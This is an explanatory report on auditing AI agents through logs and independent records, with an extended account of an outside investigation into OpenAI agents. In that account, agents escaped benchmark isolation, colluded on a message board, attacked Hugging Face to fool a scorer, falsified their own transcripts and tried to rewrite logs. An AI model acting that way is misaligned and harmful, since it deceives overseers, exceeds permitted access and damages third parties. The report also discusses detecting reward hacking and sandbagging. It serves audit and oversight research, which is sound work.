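A "world" is a possible history of the month that fits these assumptions, including the records it left. A decision rule uses only the records it reads, and it is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Suppose the agent sent either two approved emails, or those two plus an unapproved third that it left out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

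Zhao's lemma generalises this example. If a sound rule reads the same records in two possible worlds, and the claim is true in one but false in the other, the rule must return "undecidable" in both.

**Coverage.** No auditor can support the claim if the agent could have sent an unapproved email without leaving a trace in anyone else's records. More precisely, a sound rule never returns "supported" if, in every world, a violating action within the claim's scope could be added without changing the independent records the rule reads. If the claim is already false, "supported" would be wrong. If the claim is true, suppose a violating action is added and the audited party omits it from its own records. The records all stay the same but the claim becomes false, so by the lemma the rule cannot return "supported".

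**Authorization.** An approval recorded only by the agent's side cannot show that a person approved anything. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and the attachment. If even one action lacks such an approval in the independent records, no sound rule returns "supported". The proof compares the real world with a twin in which the same email went out but nobody approved it. The model allows invented approvals but not invented emails, so every record can be the same in both worlds. The result also applies when the server logs an approval but leaves out the recipient, because Alvarez might have approved sending the same document to someone else.

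**Completeness.** Sealing a log does not reveal entries that were never written. Under the same condition as the coverage result, signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log's hashes cannot justify a verdict of "supported". If the log omits an email, the audited party submits the same entries and hashes as if the email had never been sent, so every check passes. The modified coding agent in the Hearsay experiments produced logs of this kind.

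The mathematics is elementary, but the results are useful because they hold for any method of reading the log, including better AI readers. *Record Sufficiency* (November 2026), on what organisations must preserve about their decisions, already relies on the completeness result. The corollaries state what is required to support a claim, but they don't show that any particular set of records is sufficient.

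### Where the assumptions could fail

The model's independent writers are independent of the agent's team but not of the firm. In the example, the firm's IT department exports the gateway log and its identity team exports the grant log. That suits a manager checking the agent's team, but a client in a dispute with the whole firm would be better off with records from an outside email provider.

Even if the gateway accurately logs everything that passes through it, an agent with a web browser might bypass it by using a personal webmail account or uploading the document to a file-sharing site. The gateway's log would be good evidence of completeness only if the firm blocked other routes and the auditor tested the block.

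OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, so the assumption that agents never log actions they did not take is doubtful. The three corollaries hold without that assumption, because allowing for more possible histories only makes a claim harder to support. The finding against `tx-23` is less secure, because the gateway shows a shared account and only the agent's own entry links the email to the agent. An employee who had leaked a document to the press from that account would have a motive to forge such an entry.

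Finally, an approval from a signed-in account may not have come from a person, because an agent that can operate its user's browser might be able to approve its own request. Even a real approval shows little about what the person read. Asking Alvarez to approve every email separately would not necessarily help, because people who see constant requests may start to accept them automatically. Zhao therefore accepts approval in batches, as long as each grant specifies exactly what it covers.

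### What the method takes from accounting and what it omits

Zhao borrows the structure from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of historical financial information. Policy P-7 supplies the criteria, the March emails are the subject matter, and the three logs are the evidence. Zhao takes the comparison in both directions from the distinction between occurrence and completeness in ISA 315. Zhao does not call the verdicts assurance opinions, because the method leaves out three things that a professional engagement would address.

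Materiality concerns how large an error must be before it matters. Under Zhao's rule, an email sent without approval contradicts the claim whether it contains a lunch menu or a contract. A reader needs to know how many emails broke the policy and what they contained, so a good report would include both with the verdict.

Accountants also rely on sampling, as they rarely have time to check every transaction. A sample can contradict the March claim but never support it. If 1% of a firm's emails lacked approval, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 37% of the time. A program can compare structured logs in full, so email auditors may not need to sample. Auditors who have to read documents or interview people will still need to sample, and would do better to test a claim such as "fewer than 1% of emails lacked approval".

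Finally, the method does not require the auditor to be independent. The firm's own staff could complete the worksheet and call the result an audit.

The same approach works for other claims that operators commonly make. Zhao's table of them includes these:

| Claim | Evidence needed | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Matching versions of the model, tools and approval controls in the run's records | Whether the documentation covers those controls |
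| Every external action is logged | A comparison in both directions with an independent record | Actions that bypassed every record |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures, an outside copy of a hash, and a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers; whether anyone could tamper with the log |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | Results for each data source, compared with a trivial method | Performance in a new setting |

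The last row is included because averages can mislead. On a benchmark that Zhao helped build, a set of rules for spotting excessive permissions scored 0.654 out of 1 overall. A method that flagged every agent scored 0.601, and it did slightly better than the rules on two of the six data sources.

### The records an agent system needs to keep

Zhao's method extends Auditable Agents, a paper by Nian and colleagues, including Zhao, on what an auditor needs to judge a single action. A full verdict has five parts: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. Each part can fail separately. For example, a log may show that one agent called a database but not that another agent had delegated the task.

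Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if it depends on a field that is missing from every entry that could help decide it. This explains many undecidable verdicts. For example, if an email log doesn't record recipients, adding more entries without them won't help an auditor check P-7. They admit that this "is not a deep result", but operators can use it before the agent starts work by listing the fields each policy depends on and checking that the log contains them.

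Their scale for log integrity is less satisfactory. It runs from 0 (no protection) through 1 (append-only) and 2 (hash-chained) to 3 (signed). The log in state E would probably receive the top grade even though it is missing an email. Zhao's later paper corrects this by treating completeness as a separate condition.

Better records need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call, blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, and wrongly stopped or held 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It may not do as well against attackers who adapt to it, but the short delay is good evidence that this kind of recording is practical.

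Recovering information afterwards is much harder. Nian and colleagues also describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. It correctly attributed about 82 to 87% of the text in the main tests, but only 21 to 25% when the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers. The method cannot show whether an action complied with a policy, so it would not help with `tx-31`.

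Nian and colleagues propose that developers publish an Auditability Card to show outsiders what they could check. Developers would use it to answer six questions about the actions the system records, the phases it records, the policies an auditor can check, the chain of responsibility, the log's integrity, and what happens when logs are missing. Before signing a contract, a buyer could use the card to see whether a claim like the firm's could be decided.

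### What laws and standards require of logs

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, the main European rule on AI logs, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

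Many email agents fall outside this rule. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. An agent that emails documents to an outside lawyer is probably not high-risk, while one that screens job applicants and emails the rejections may well be.

The rule is also not yet in force. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems. Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, says one reason for the delay is that technical standards arrived late.

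Once the duties apply, providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. A firm that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted its March logs by October.

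Two standards and an internet draft are meant to fill in the detail.

| Document | What it covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Common logging capabilities and a model for the recorded information | Final draft since spring 2026; at approval stage 50.20 from 28 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the EU AI Act | Draft; under approval in late September 2026 |
| AIMS | Identity, permissions and audit records for agents | First working-group draft, September 2026 |

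ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI system logging, designed for use with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on it. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European draft connects it to the Act. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. As of October, the EU had published only one such standard for the Act, on quality management, so companies cannot yet rely on that presumption for their logs.

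Companies may have little time to prepare once the standards are published. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists publication for 30 May 2027, and its *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed the European edition of the international standard for that June. Even if both arrive on time, companies will have about six months before the first deadline. The table of contents in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the May version of prEN 18229-1, has headings for choosing which events to log and for storing and protecting the log, but none for comparing the log with another party's record.

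AIMS (AI Identity Management System) comes closest to the email case. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposed an early version in February. AIMS is now an unfinished draft of a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and it creates no legal duty. It uses an authorization server like the one in the example. The draft states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", which is consistent with the finding against `tx-23`.

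AIMS also requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. One is the action the agent requested, but AIMS does not require details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent sent an email but not to whom, which would make P-7 undecidable. AIMS leaves the policy itself to each organisation.

Zhao wants standards to tie each approval to the exact details it covers and to name a second writer for every kind of consequential action. Organisations would then routinely compare the two records, and documentation would identify the version of each approval control. To limit the loss of privacy, the second record should contain only the fields the decision rule needs. For P-7, the gateway could record the sending program, the recipient, the time and the attachment's hash, and would not need to keep the attachment itself.

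## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, three outside investigators had to work out what more than a thousand OpenAI agents had done, using transcripts that some of the agents had tampered with. OpenAI held nearly all the evidence and decided which questions the investigators could ask about it.

### The attack

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but according to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through the software that supplied their code packages. By 13 July, they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board.

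Many of these agents had impossible tasks, because in an estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's programs the specified weakness does not lead to the flag. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the right flag for any task, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had not set up that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

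Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible at least a week after the first signs of trouble, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

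Most of the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to hide cheating they had already done. OpenAI first said the agents had wanted to steal the benchmark's answers, but the investigators came to a different view after having a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted answers or other agents' transcripts. The two motives often overlapped, and the investigators had little time to check the model's labels.

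### What OpenAI agreed to

On 29 July, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI's staff use them or only test them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning change over time?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
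7. Did the design of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The others resemble questions from a proposal that METR had published the day before.

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It said an agent first gained administrator access to the package software on 26 June, and the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, which is probably why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

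The investigators were to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, which did most of the reading. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

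The agreement excluded a good deal:

- the message boards that agents had been using in training since May
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- any attacks on other organisations that were not a step towards Hugging Face
- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the full extent of the security breach
- OpenAI's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat
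- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances

Most of the seven questions concern the agents' conduct, and several of the excluded topics concern the conduct of OpenAI itself. The investigators also did not check OpenAI's account of the incident, a 37-page report that, according to Fortune, the company published on the same day as their own 91-page report. They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their scope.

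### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

The investigators ended up with far better evidence than they started with, largely because they measured what was missing.

| Visit | Transcripts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | About 30% of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Slightly over 90% of the activity on the message board |

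OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses. It also supplied a copy of the message board, but the full 1.2 million entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Most entries were fragments of files, which is why there were so many more than 70,000. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. They proposed a list of broader datasets but offered to continue without them if they could say in their report what data was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the data.

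On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six of the fifteen. It also repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The company then searched for transcripts that mentioned the message board and collected about 1,200, some of which the investigators already had.

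With the smaller set, the investigators had been unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was, or whether a name on the board always belonged to the same agent. With the larger set, they could follow a message from the agent that wrote it to the agents that acted on it. They also found that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If the work had ended after the two days OpenAI first planned, they would have reported on the transcripts without knowing that some entries were false.

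OpenAI deserves credit for reopening the work twice, as the investigators say. But it turned down the first request for broader data and collected that data only after a draft report stated that most of the relevant activity was probably missing. An auditor who can publish an estimate of how much data is missing gives the company a reason to supply it.

### Testing for completeness

The investigators repeated the test on the larger set of transcripts, with another 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July.

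| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

This is the accountant's test of completeness. The message board served as an unplanned second record because the package software had stored the messages separately from the transcripts. In most of the six partial matches, the transcript had ended too early or had lost some activity when the agent's computing environment was reset to an earlier state.

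Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured slightly over 90% of it. A sample of 100 doesn't quite justify the first figure. Finding 99 authors out of 100 is consistent with a true share as low as about 94.5%, and finding 93 actions out of 100 is consistent with anything from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity is consistent with the figure for the transcripts. The test clearly rules out another gap like the one in August, when most of the relevant activity was missing.

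It provides less information about actions unrelated to the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without visiting the board would have left no message to trace, and OpenAI's search would not have selected its transcript. Agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages sent through the package software. The investigators thought this figure was plausible but did not examine it carefully.

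The board was not entirely reliable either. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages and never saw one succeed, but they had no transcripts from the days when deletion would have been easiest.

Hugging Face's logs would have been a better starting point for investigating the attack itself because OpenAI did not control them, although its agents had broken into some of the systems involved. The investigators used Hugging Face's published timeline for technical details, but their report does not mention trying to match the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recorded with the transcripts. That comparison would have shown whether agents outside the dataset took part.

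### Reconstructing the time of each action

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not feasibly recover them all. The missing times made it hard to answer one of the seven questions, the order of events across a thousand agents.

The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They estimated the times of the steps in between by assuming that each step took equally long. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:20, with nine steps in between, they would estimate that the fifth step happened at 10:10.

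They tested the method by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such trials, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The trials came disproportionately from stretches where agents had checked the time often.

They also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions to check their estimates. For ten of these, the agent had seen the time, and the estimates were accurate to within seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Twenty actions are enough to rule out a large general fault in the method, such as a wrong time zone, but not to find occasional errors of several hours. The check also relied on times supplied by OpenAI, the company under investigation.

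The reconstructed times are precise enough for most of the report, because the main phases of the attack lasted hours, but they are too coarse to show which of two agents made a discovery first. In one case, the reconstructed time placed an act of tampering before the message board existed, and the investigators concluded that the time or the classification was probably wrong. They would not have needed to reconstruct the times if the harness had stored one with every action, as the Agent Flight Recorder does.

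### OpenAI's word that nothing was missing

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. The message test offers some support for this, since more than one message in a hundred would have lacked an author if OpenAI had held back many transcripts from agents that wrote on the board. The test could not detect the removal of passages in which the agent sent no message.

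The investigators also had to trust OpenAI about the first part of the period. The company said it had moved to a fresh copy of the package software on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. The investigators saw one transcript from before that date, and OpenAI attested that they were missing no critical steps. Nothing in the report suggests that these statements were untrue, but outsiders could not check them because nobody outside OpenAI held a hash of the transcripts from the time of the attack.

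### Transcripts the agents had falsified

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified, so those parts of the transcripts did not match what had happened on the agents' computers. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed at least one agent that the investigators already knew had falsified tool calls.

All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot. In one, a harmless command appeared to produce an output it could not have produced. The agents wanted to convince the imagined scorer that they had found their flags legitimately, and they rarely discussed deceiving people. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts.

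Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have been able to see successful falsification, since it is meant to be hidden. They think it unlikely that they missed much, because the gap between crude tests and tampering that leaves no trace is large, and they would have expected to see attempts in between. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied, when agents openly shared their techniques on the board.

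The evidence is weaker for the following week. Many agents also aimed to rewrite earlier parts of their transcripts, though the investigators found no case of one succeeding by 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems, which could have given them new ways to do it. The investigators could not examine that period because OpenAI left it out, which also made the evidence from the earlier week harder to trust.

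#### Which safeguards would have revealed the changes

| Problem | Hash chain alone | Anchor held outside OpenAI | Second writer the agents could not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent causes a false entry during the run | No | No | Yes, if it recorded what really ran |
| An agent rewrites earlier entries | Only a careless change | Yes, for entries already anchored | Yes |
| OpenAI removes a passage before sharing the transcript | Only a careless change | Yes, for entries already anchored | Yes, if an outsider ran it |
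| A reset erases recent activity | Perhaps, as a gap | Yes, if the lost entries had been anchored | Yes |

The falsified tool calls belong in the first row. They were false when the harness recorded them, so neither a hash chain nor an anchor would have exposed them. An invoice agent that falsified its tool calls could leave its firm with a false log even if the firm acted in good faith and the harness worked correctly.

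An anchor would have helped more with the other problems. If OpenAI had regularly sent hashes of its transcripts to an outsider, the investigators could have shown, without relying on OpenAI's word, that nobody had changed the entries after they were anchored, including agents during the later break-in and employees before the handover. The anchor would have had to be outside the company's network, because agents had gained administrator rights within it.

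Only a separate recorder could have exposed the false entries directly, and it would have had to be in the right place. A copy of the model's messages would have matched the transcript, as with the false test results in the Hearsay experiments. A record of processes exposed the deception in those experiments, but these agents might have been able to tamper with a recorder on their own machine. Logs kept by outside services would have helped expose any disguised action that reached those services, but not a command that only changed files on the agent's own machine.

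The investigators found so many cases because the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts and the agents often described the result in their reasoning. A separate search found no agent that had manipulated its reasoning to fool the scorer. OpenAI had supplied the raw reasoning, which customers of its hosted models do not receive, so an ordinary firm's auditor would have had less evidence. Even the raw reasoning would stop helping if agents learned to leave such details out.

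### OpenAI's right to redact

Under the agreement, the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. OpenAI sent comments, redactions or both four times between 2 and 24 August, and it also commented on structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators made some changes in response.

These terms were better than those for METR's (2025) review of safety experiments on gpt-oss, OpenAI's openly downloadable model. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish that review. This time OpenAI could remove facts from the report but had no agreed right to approve it as a whole.

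The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. They left out one passage about whether falsified tool calls would fool the scorer, because it was too ambiguous to paraphrase safely. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model, some figures, and much of the information about resets.

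According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. Readers cannot verify this, but it is more useful than no statement, because the investigators could not honestly have published it if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention the cut.

The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this concern affected some of their decisions while drafting the report and negotiating the redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. The admission makes the report easier to assess. Still, the wording and emphasis reflect, to some unknown degree, a wish to keep OpenAI and its competitors willing to allow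 outside investigations.

### The dispute over independence

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited the investigation of a plane crash in this way (reported in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). In the United States, a federal agency investigates air accidents, and manufacturers contribute expertise but do not choose the questions.

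Kahn asks why the investigators had only six days, why they could not use the main model, and why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. On the last point, the investigators estimated that their transcripts lacked a little under 10% of the activity on the message board. They attributed part of the gap to resets and did not know why some transcripts ended early, so this estimate does not show that OpenAI discarded a tenth of its logs.

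Other critics objected to calling the work independent because OpenAI could redact the report, supplied the computing power, and would decide whether to invite the same investigators back. In their view, the company got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny.

Wijk and colleagues were more favourable, calling the exercise an "excellent precedent". They valued OpenAI's decision to bring in outsiders while its own investigation was still under way, and praised its staff for answering questions openly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. OpenAI had also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

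The critics are right about the scope. OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, so there is no outside assessment of whether it should have stopped the agents sooner. The findings about the agents withstand criticism better, because several reflect poorly on OpenAI and the investigators published their methods, sample sizes and known errors. The terms of the investigation seem to have limited what the investigators could examine much more than what they concluded.

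Kahn wants a regulator that can investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. OpenAI's leadership has not ruled out something similar. According to notes quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters in Congress in July that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense". He did not, in that remark, commit the company to any particular powers for the auditor.

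### METR's proposal for future incidents

METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents clearly act against the intentions of their developers or users, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead each investigation, or at least review it closely. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents at the largest developers, so there would be many to choose from. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had already argued that existing incident reporting was not enough to understand incidents involving agents.

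As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would first establish what happened. They would examine the models involved, the safeguards in place, the agents' reasoning, any deception or collusion, and whether the agents might have done something worse. They would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedy would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones to give the public basic facts sooner.

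The work at OpenAI came closest to one of these early investigations.

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, about 5% of the agents; none to the main model |
| Study complete transcripts or the original environments | Transcripts with slightly over 90% of the activity on the message board |
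| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Retrain models without parts of that data, to find the cause | Out of scope |

Companies will be most reluctant to give the access described in the last two rows, because training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. Retraining a large model several times would also be expensive. Without such evidence, outsiders can describe what agents did and how they reasoned about it, but only the company can judge why its training produced agents that behaved this way and whether the next ones will differ.

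For the test in the first row, companies would have to plan to keep a copy of the model and let investigators run it in isolation to see whether it would behave the same way again. Taking a model out of service after it has attacked another company is still sensible, and Altman said in July that OpenAI had permanently deactivated this one.

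## Using AI models to read the logs

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 OpenAI transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, very roughly three-quarters of an English word.) Even if each were one million tokens long, one person reading 240 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read them all. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models.

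OpenAI at first let them process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third. They used roughly $400,000 of free credit, or about $300 per transcript, which is far less than a human reader would cost.

OpenAI's own review of its agents' past activity is much larger, with 50 petabytes of records to check, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting. OpenAI calculated that one person would need about 66 million years to read that much plain text. It uses AI to help sift the records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Delays in finding incidents matter to the victims. OpenAI discovered only in late September that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June.

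### The errors of METR's AI analysts

The analysis agents often directed large groups of other agents, and together they wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could by hand. But a single message or line of reasoning was hard to understand without a lot of context, and the agents' reports often did not highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

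Some of the errors the investigators caught were basic. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early version of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model that sorted the message board's contents distinguished attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs so poorly that the investigators merged the two categories. They expect that other errors remain.

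Errors of judgement were harder to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to look again, it suggested that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators therefore worry that their report is too charitable about the agents' reasoning, or makes the agents' teamwork sound more impressive than it was.

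The investigators also could not rule out that the AI models analyzing the logs had deceived them. One of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the models in the attack, and reading hundreds of transcripts about agents colluding might have made it more inclined to collude. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that no human could have done the work in the time available. Their firmest findings are those they could check against other evidence, such as the share of messages they traced to a transcript. Descriptions of an agent's thinking that another agent chose and summarised deserve less confidence.

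### The Hall and Thompson study

The investigators had no measure of how often their analysts were wrong. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this by testing AI readers on transcripts that people had already labelled. Most of the transcripts came from MALT, a METR dataset of agents working on software and research tasks. Human reviewers had labelled some of them for misbehaviour in 2025, and METR had tested how well models could find the same cases.

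Hall and Thompson repeated those tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset of risky actions agents had taken for real users. Two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. The researchers suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording to keep the results comparable. Safeguards also hindered METR's work at OpenAI until the company gave the investigators a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters for hacking content. An auditor who plans to use a commercial model should test it on real logs before the audit begins.

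The study looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. In reward hacking, an agent games the score instead of doing the task. In sandbagging, it deliberately performs below its ability, for example to hide a dangerous skill. With each reader wrongly flagging 5% of the harmless transcripts (a 5% false-positive rate), the best readers caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

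The result for reward hacking is impressive, but some cases were easy. In one, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the program that graded its work and wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now accept every submission. Every model that read the log flagged this. Such clear evidence may become less common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that several properties that let one model follow another's actions and reasoning are weakening.

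The figure for sandbagging is less certain because the examples were mostly artificial. Researchers had typically told a model to sabotage its task and then edited that instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

Hall and Thompson did not test whether a model judges models from the same company more leniently, though they have begun to study this. METR's experience doesn't settle the question either. GPT-5.6 Sol was too sympathetic to other OpenAI agents, but the investigators did not report giving the same transcripts to another company's model, which might have been just as sympathetic.

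### Why most flags can be false alarms

A false-positive rate of a few per cent sounds low, but it can bury an auditor in false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose an operator has a million transcripts, 0.1% of which contain a violation. A reader catches 98% of the violations and wrongly flags 3% of the harmless transcripts. (These rates are invented for the example.)

| | Violation | Harmless | Total |
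|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 29,970 | 30,950 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 969,030 | 969,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 3% of the flags mark real cases. At the rates Hall and Thompson measured for sandbagging, the share would be under 2%, with 800 real cases among 50,750 flags.

A person still has to check the 30,950 flags. At ten minutes each, this would take one reviewer nearly three working years, and they would find a real violation about every five hours. Ten minutes is optimistic for a transcript of several million tokens. A tired reviewer may also start dismissing flags without reading them properly, which would make the AI reader's 98% detection rate of little use.

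*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) describes a similar problem in an economic analysis of regulators. When there are too few people to review what an AI flags, the false-positive rate matters as much as the detection rate. Partial investment in AI monitoring can then create a backlog instead of deterring violations. For an auditor with a fixed number of reviewers, a reader that catches 90% of violations and flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts would be far more useful than the one in the table. It would produce about 1,900 flags, and nearly half would be real violations.

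A smaller share of flags are false when violations are common. If 10% of the million transcripts contained a violation, 78% of the flags would be real. AI readers are therefore better suited to an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where many of the agents had plainly misbehaved, than to routine checks on an operator whose agents rarely misbehave.

#### Estimating how common violations are

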